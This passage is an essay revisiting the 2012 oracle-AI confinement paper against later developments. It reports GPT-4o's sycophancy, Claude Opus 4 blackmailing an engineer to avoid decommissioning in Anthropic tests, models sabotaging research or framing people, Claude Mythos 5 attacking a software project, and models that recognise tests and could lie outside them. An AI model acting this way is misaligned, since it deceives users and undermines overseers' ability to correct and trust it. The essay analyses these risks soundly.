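The 2012 argument applies even to a system with an ordinary goal, because such a system can have a reason to manipulate whoever stands in its way. Mythos 5 did roughly that, and there is no sign that it had any goal beyond completing the challenge.

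### One owner or many users

Keeping an oracle within a small project creates another danger, because only its owners would have access to its answers, and they could use them to gain wealth or political power. The more capable the oracle, the more its safety would depend on the owners.

This monopoly has not come about. Several companies sell access to advanced models, and others give models away. But some power over the answers remains concentrated. In discussing the debating experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers can decide which positions their models argue for. Developers would have this influence even if everyone had equal access. The researchers also note that cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with richer rivals.

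Wide access has brought a different kind of harm, AI-assisted hacking. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in these attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not a new type, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

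These attacks complicate the paper's claim that less capable systems pose little threat. The claim remains plausible for a machine that outwits its keepers, which takes great ability, but it is wrong about harm in general. A criminal who already knows what he wants to do needs only a model that saves him time, and the total damage depends on how many such people have one. Small models can also be made persuasive. In 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a second model to pick the most persuasive replies from a small model that anyone can download. The small model became at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a far larger model.

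The two dangers call for opposite remedies, because limiting access to a few users makes misuse by strangers less likely but gives those few more power over everyone else. Anthropic's decision to hold back new frontier models until its misuse filters improve is a step towards limiting access. While the pause lasts, outsiders may not have access to models that the company's own staff can use.

### The oracle's own interests

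Armstrong and colleagues also worried about harm to the oracle. If such a machine had interests that matter morally, confining it and resetting it after every answer might wrong it. Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. On 8 October 2026 it nevertheless announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards them, as Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026). The ban took effect on 12 November and applies only in extreme cases. It covers how users treat the models, not confinement or resets. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer.

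## How the systems are trained and their answers checked

In 2012 nobody knew how to build an AI as capable as the one Armstrong and colleagues described, so they considered several ways to build one. Programmers might write the whole system by hand, or write a simpler "seed" program that would improve its own code. They might also imitate evolution by generating many candidate programs, keeping the best and varying them.

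"Thinking Inside the Box: Controlling and Using an Oracle AI" assumes, for most of its analysis, a machine with two parts. An intelligence module predicts what each possible action would lead to, and a utility function scores how desirable each outcome is. The machine chooses the action with the highest expected score. A traditional chess program is built roughly like this, with one part that searches through moves and another that scores positions. This separation is convenient for safety research because designers could, in principle, replace the machine's goals without changing its intelligence.

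A language model's knowledge and behaviour are stored in the same billions of numerical weights, with no separate part for its goals. A training program adjusts these weights automatically. To change how a model behaves, developers have to train it further or give it different instructions, and neither method shows them what goals the model now has.

### What a text predictor learns

Training starts with existing text. Given "The answer is a", the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually comes next in the text, say "question", more probable. The usual penalty is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model assigned to that token. The penalty is 1.39 if *p* is 25% and 0.69 if *p* is 50%.

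*Simulators*, by the pseudonymous researcher janus (2022), argued that a system trained only this way is not an oracle, a genie or an agent. An oracle should try to give true answers, but a text predictor learns to continue text realistically, including text by people who are wrong. If someone types a question, the model may answer it, add more questions or continue it as the opening of a short story. One user got a correct answer only after telling the model to simulate a "supersmart" version of itself.

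The argument about agents matters more for safety. An agent that valued accurate prediction would have reasons to make future text easier to predict, to improve itself and to prevent people from shutting it down. Text prediction gives a model no such incentives, because nobody acts on its predictions during training and the text it has to predict already exists. janus proposed calling these models simulators. Just as the laws of physics can produce a person who schemes to survive, a model can produce a character who does so without necessarily sharing the character's aims.

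*Simulators* came out in September 2022, almost three months before ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the further training that chatbots go through. The model first learns from a broad set of ideal responses written by people or other models. It then writes its own responses to prompts, and training makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. This further training makes the model answer questions and follow instructions reliably, so in practice it does behave like an oracle or a genie.

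Researchers disagree about how training on human ratings changes a model. The model may still be a predictor that has learned to play one character, a helpful assistant, nearly all the time, or it may have gained something more like goals of its own. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) thought the predictor view plausible for language models in general but were unsure that it was the best description after training on human feedback.

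Even if the predictor view is right, a model could still be unsafe. Hubinger and colleagues warned that a model might predict the output of another AI without its users realising. For example, if a user asks for a brilliant research paper dated 2040, the model may infer that an AI would probably have written it and imitate that AI, including any attempt to mislead the reader. And when a program carries out a model's commands, an email the model sends while imitating a fraudster does the same damage as a real fraudster's.

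### Rewards from people

Armstrong and colleagues considered training an oracle by rewarding good answers, and saw two dangers. The oracle might learn to manipulate the people who give the rewards, or it might learn a different rule from the one they intended. For example, an oracle rewarded for telling the truth could instead learn to say whatever those people will accept as true, which gives the same answers until they make a mistake.

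OpenAI ran into a mild version of both problems in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was markedly more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and began restoring the earlier version on 28 April.

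The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not isolate the effect of the ratings, but it said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

The checks before release missed the problem partly because they relied on users' approval, which had also helped cause it. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and tracked their ratings, preferences and patterns of use. These users seemed to like it, as people generally do when a model has learned to please them. The company's standard tests also looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' response was positive.

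Experiments suggest that this weakness in user ratings is general. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. People who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers higher and trusted it more, so training a model on their ratings would reinforce the sycophancy.

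Training strengthens whatever earns good ratings, and flattery sometimes does, so a model can learn to flatter users without planning to manipulate them. The GPT-4o episode shows that the reward Armstrong and colleagues worried about can push a much weaker system toward the deception they feared, and that its makers can fail to notice until after release. It does not show that the model deceived anyone deliberately.

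### Learning the wrong rule

Anthropic has studied how far good behaviour in training carries over to new situations by placing models in fictional dilemmas where they can pursue a goal by unethical means. In one, a model with access to email learns that a company is about to decommission it and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. Some models, including Claude Opus 4, tried to blackmail him.

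*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the problem to Claude 4's training in harmless behaviour, nearly all of which consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. That had been enough for models used mainly for chat, but the lessons did not carry over well when the model could use tools. In the 2012 paper's terms, Anthropic had trained Claude to behave well mostly as an oracle, and it behaved worse as a genie.

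The researchers then compared several kinds of extra training for Claude Sonnet 4. The rates below are averages over three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Approximate size, in tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | 29 million | About 3% |
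| A larger set of those examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The second row is the most worrying for training an AI by example, because the model still misbehaved about two thirds as often as before, even though every example showed an AI doing the right thing in a situation very like the test. The last row is the most encouraging, because training on examples in which an AI only advised a person facing a dilemma improved what the model did when it faced one itself. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's principles more closely, and without that step the misbehavior rate was 19%.

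Kutasov and colleagues also found that the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They think the model was treating the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and falling back on what it had read about fictional AIs. This fits janus's idea that a model plays characters. So Kutasov and colleagues trained models on new stories about AIs that behave well, along with documents about Claude's principles, and in one experiment the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

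The paper's warning about generalisation was sound, but the problem is easier to address than it might have seemed in 2012. The evidence comes mostly from small and medium-sized models tested on a limited set of scenarios. The researchers do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training reward cheating.

### Instructions in ordinary language

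Armstrong and colleagues doubted that people could make an AI safe by giving it rules in ordinary words. A rule such as "do not harm anyone" does not specify what counts as harm. A surgeon cuts people open, a journalist may ruin a politician's career, and a doctor who withholds bad news may do more harm than one who delivers it. People interpret such rules using shared knowledge, which Armstrong and colleagues could not assume a machine would have.

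Language models have much of that knowledge because they learned from human writing, and their developers now rely on it. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, introduced a new version of the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI wants models to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the document covers which instructions take priority in a conflict and how models should use a person's earlier conversations as evidence of what they want. Anthropic's equivalent, called a constitution, explains how Claude should act and why.

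This part of the 2012 analysis has held up worst, at least as an account of what machines can understand. A current chatbot can explain why a surgeon doesn't break the rule against harm. But a model can understand a rule and not follow it, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it attacked a software project in a way that it had separately called harmful. Kutasov and colleagues recognised the risk that a model might memorise the constitution without adopting it. Models that recalled the document better also tended to behave better, which suggests that they had adopted some of it. Yet even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers when the researchers asked what Claude thinks and when they asked "what do you think".

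OpenAI has also said that its current models do not yet fully reflect its updated Model Spec, according to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) that cites Reuters. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they do not teach a model what to do in hard cases. Armstrong and colleagues would have recognised this objection, because hard cases are the ones that make ordinary language risky.

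### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

Armstrong later worked on a reward that would give an oracle no reason to manipulate its readers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) called this design a counterfactual oracle in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They assumed a worst case in which the machine is arbitrarily intelligent and wants to escape, and some answer would persuade people to release it.

The procedure has four steps:

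1. Someone asks the oracle to forecast a quantity that people can measure later, such as a company's profit.
2. The oracle gives its forecast.
3. A random process decides whether to hide the forecast. The chance of this is small, perhaps one in a hundred.
4. If the forecast stays visible, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read it. If the process hides the forecast, nobody ever reads it. An automated system waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

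The reward is

*R* = *I*_E × *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *F* is the true value and *o* the forecast. *I*_E equals 1 if the forecast is hidden and 0 if it is not. *S* is a proper scoring rule, which is a formula that gives the best expected score to an honest forecast. One such rule is −(*F* − *o*)², whose highest possible value is zero.

Under this rule, the oracle receives no reward for persuading a reader, because its reward is zero whenever someone reads the answer. It does best by forecasting what would happen if nobody saw its forecast.

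Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated this with 26 fictional companies whose investors react to forecasts. If people read the forecast, a company's profit becomes 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would otherwise earn 6, a published forecast of 6 raises profit to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so the forecast is wrong. A published forecast of 10.5 would come true, because it would raise profit to 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5.

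| Forecast | Profit if people read it | Score if the oracle is rewarded for published forecasts | Score if the oracle is rewarded only for hidden forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.8 | −3.24 | 0 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 | −20.25 |

An oracle rewarded for published forecasts does best by announcing 10.5, because publishing that forecast changes the outcome to match it. A counterfactual oracle, which is rewarded only for hidden forecasts, does best by announcing 6. When Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network as a counterfactual oracle, its error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

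That remaining error is one of the design's drawbacks, and it arises because the oracle describes a world in which nobody has read its forecast. Learning is also slow. If the random process hides one forecast in a hundred, the oracle needs about 500,000 questions to get 5,000 training examples. The automated system must be impossible to manipulate and able to score the answer. To ask whether a medical treatment works, for instance, people have to be ready to test the treatment even when they can't see the oracle's answer. When an answer is hidden, they also must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might anticipate this and forecast a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

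Text prediction is partly protected in the same way. The training program scores the model against text that already exists, so the model's predictions cannot change that text. The protection is weaker over the long run because today's models write some of the text that developers will use to train later ones. The scores also measure how well the model matches what people wrote, which often differs from the truth.

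When a model is trained on human feedback, its reward depends on how a person reacts to its answer, which is what the counterfactual oracle was designed to avoid. Using a second model to imitate people's judgments doesn't help much, since it will tend to reward the same flattery that people do. Developers also train models on tasks that a program can score, such as mathematics problems with known answers. The reward then doesn't depend on a reader's reaction, but this works only if the model cannot fool the program.

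### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, is a prominent current defender of the oracle. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would track their uncertainty, so that the system reports several explanations when the evidence is not enough to tell which is right. It would not learn by imitating people or trying to please them, which is meant to avoid the sycophancy that human ratings encourage.

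Bengio and colleagues hope that their Scientist AI could speed up research and guard against dangerous agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and a separate program would block the action if the estimate was too high. This resembles the checks and balances described in the 2012 paper, except that the Scientist AI has no goals of its own.

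The proposal faces some of the old objections to oracles. A programmer could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by adding a loop like WebGPT's. Somebody also has to define harm before the system can estimate it. Even an honest forecast can change what it describes once people read it, as in the example of the 26 companies. Companies also have an economic incentive to favor agents, though this is less of a problem for the guard, because a company could use one alongside its agents.

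### Test questions

To check an oracle's answers, Armstrong and colleagues suggested mixing in test questions whose answers its keepers already know. If the oracle answers 1,000 randomly chosen test questions without a mistake, the keepers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.3%. An oracle with an error rate *p* passes all 1,000 with probability (1 − *p*)^1000, which is about 5% when *p* is 0.3% and about 0.004% when *p* is 1%.

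An error rate of 0.3% would be excellent for a small project that asked a few hundred questions. But if each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users asked one question a week, up to 3.6 million of the weekly answers would be wrong. The calculation also assumes that the test questions are a fair sample of the real ones, which is hard to arrange when people want an oracle mainly for questions that nobody else can answer.

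Training can also spoil a test. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to its blackmail test, and the blackmail rate fell nearly to zero. But in very different situations, the model still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it hides a problem without fixing it. For their experiments, they used models whose initial training had finished before Anthropic published the test, so that the training data could not have included descriptions of it.

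The 2012 paper warned of a more basic failure, in which the oracle can tell a test from real use. An oracle that answers every test question correctly but lies in 10% of its other answers would pass even a million tests, and its keepers would calculate a tiny error rate that applies only to tests. Advanced models now often recognise that they may be in a test, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

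Good results are harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested, even though it may not behave differently. Developers can avoid part of the problem by checking a random sample of answers from real use, since the model has no test to recognise when it gives them. This works for a computer program or a sum, but checks on advice that takes years to prove right or wrong may come too late to be useful.
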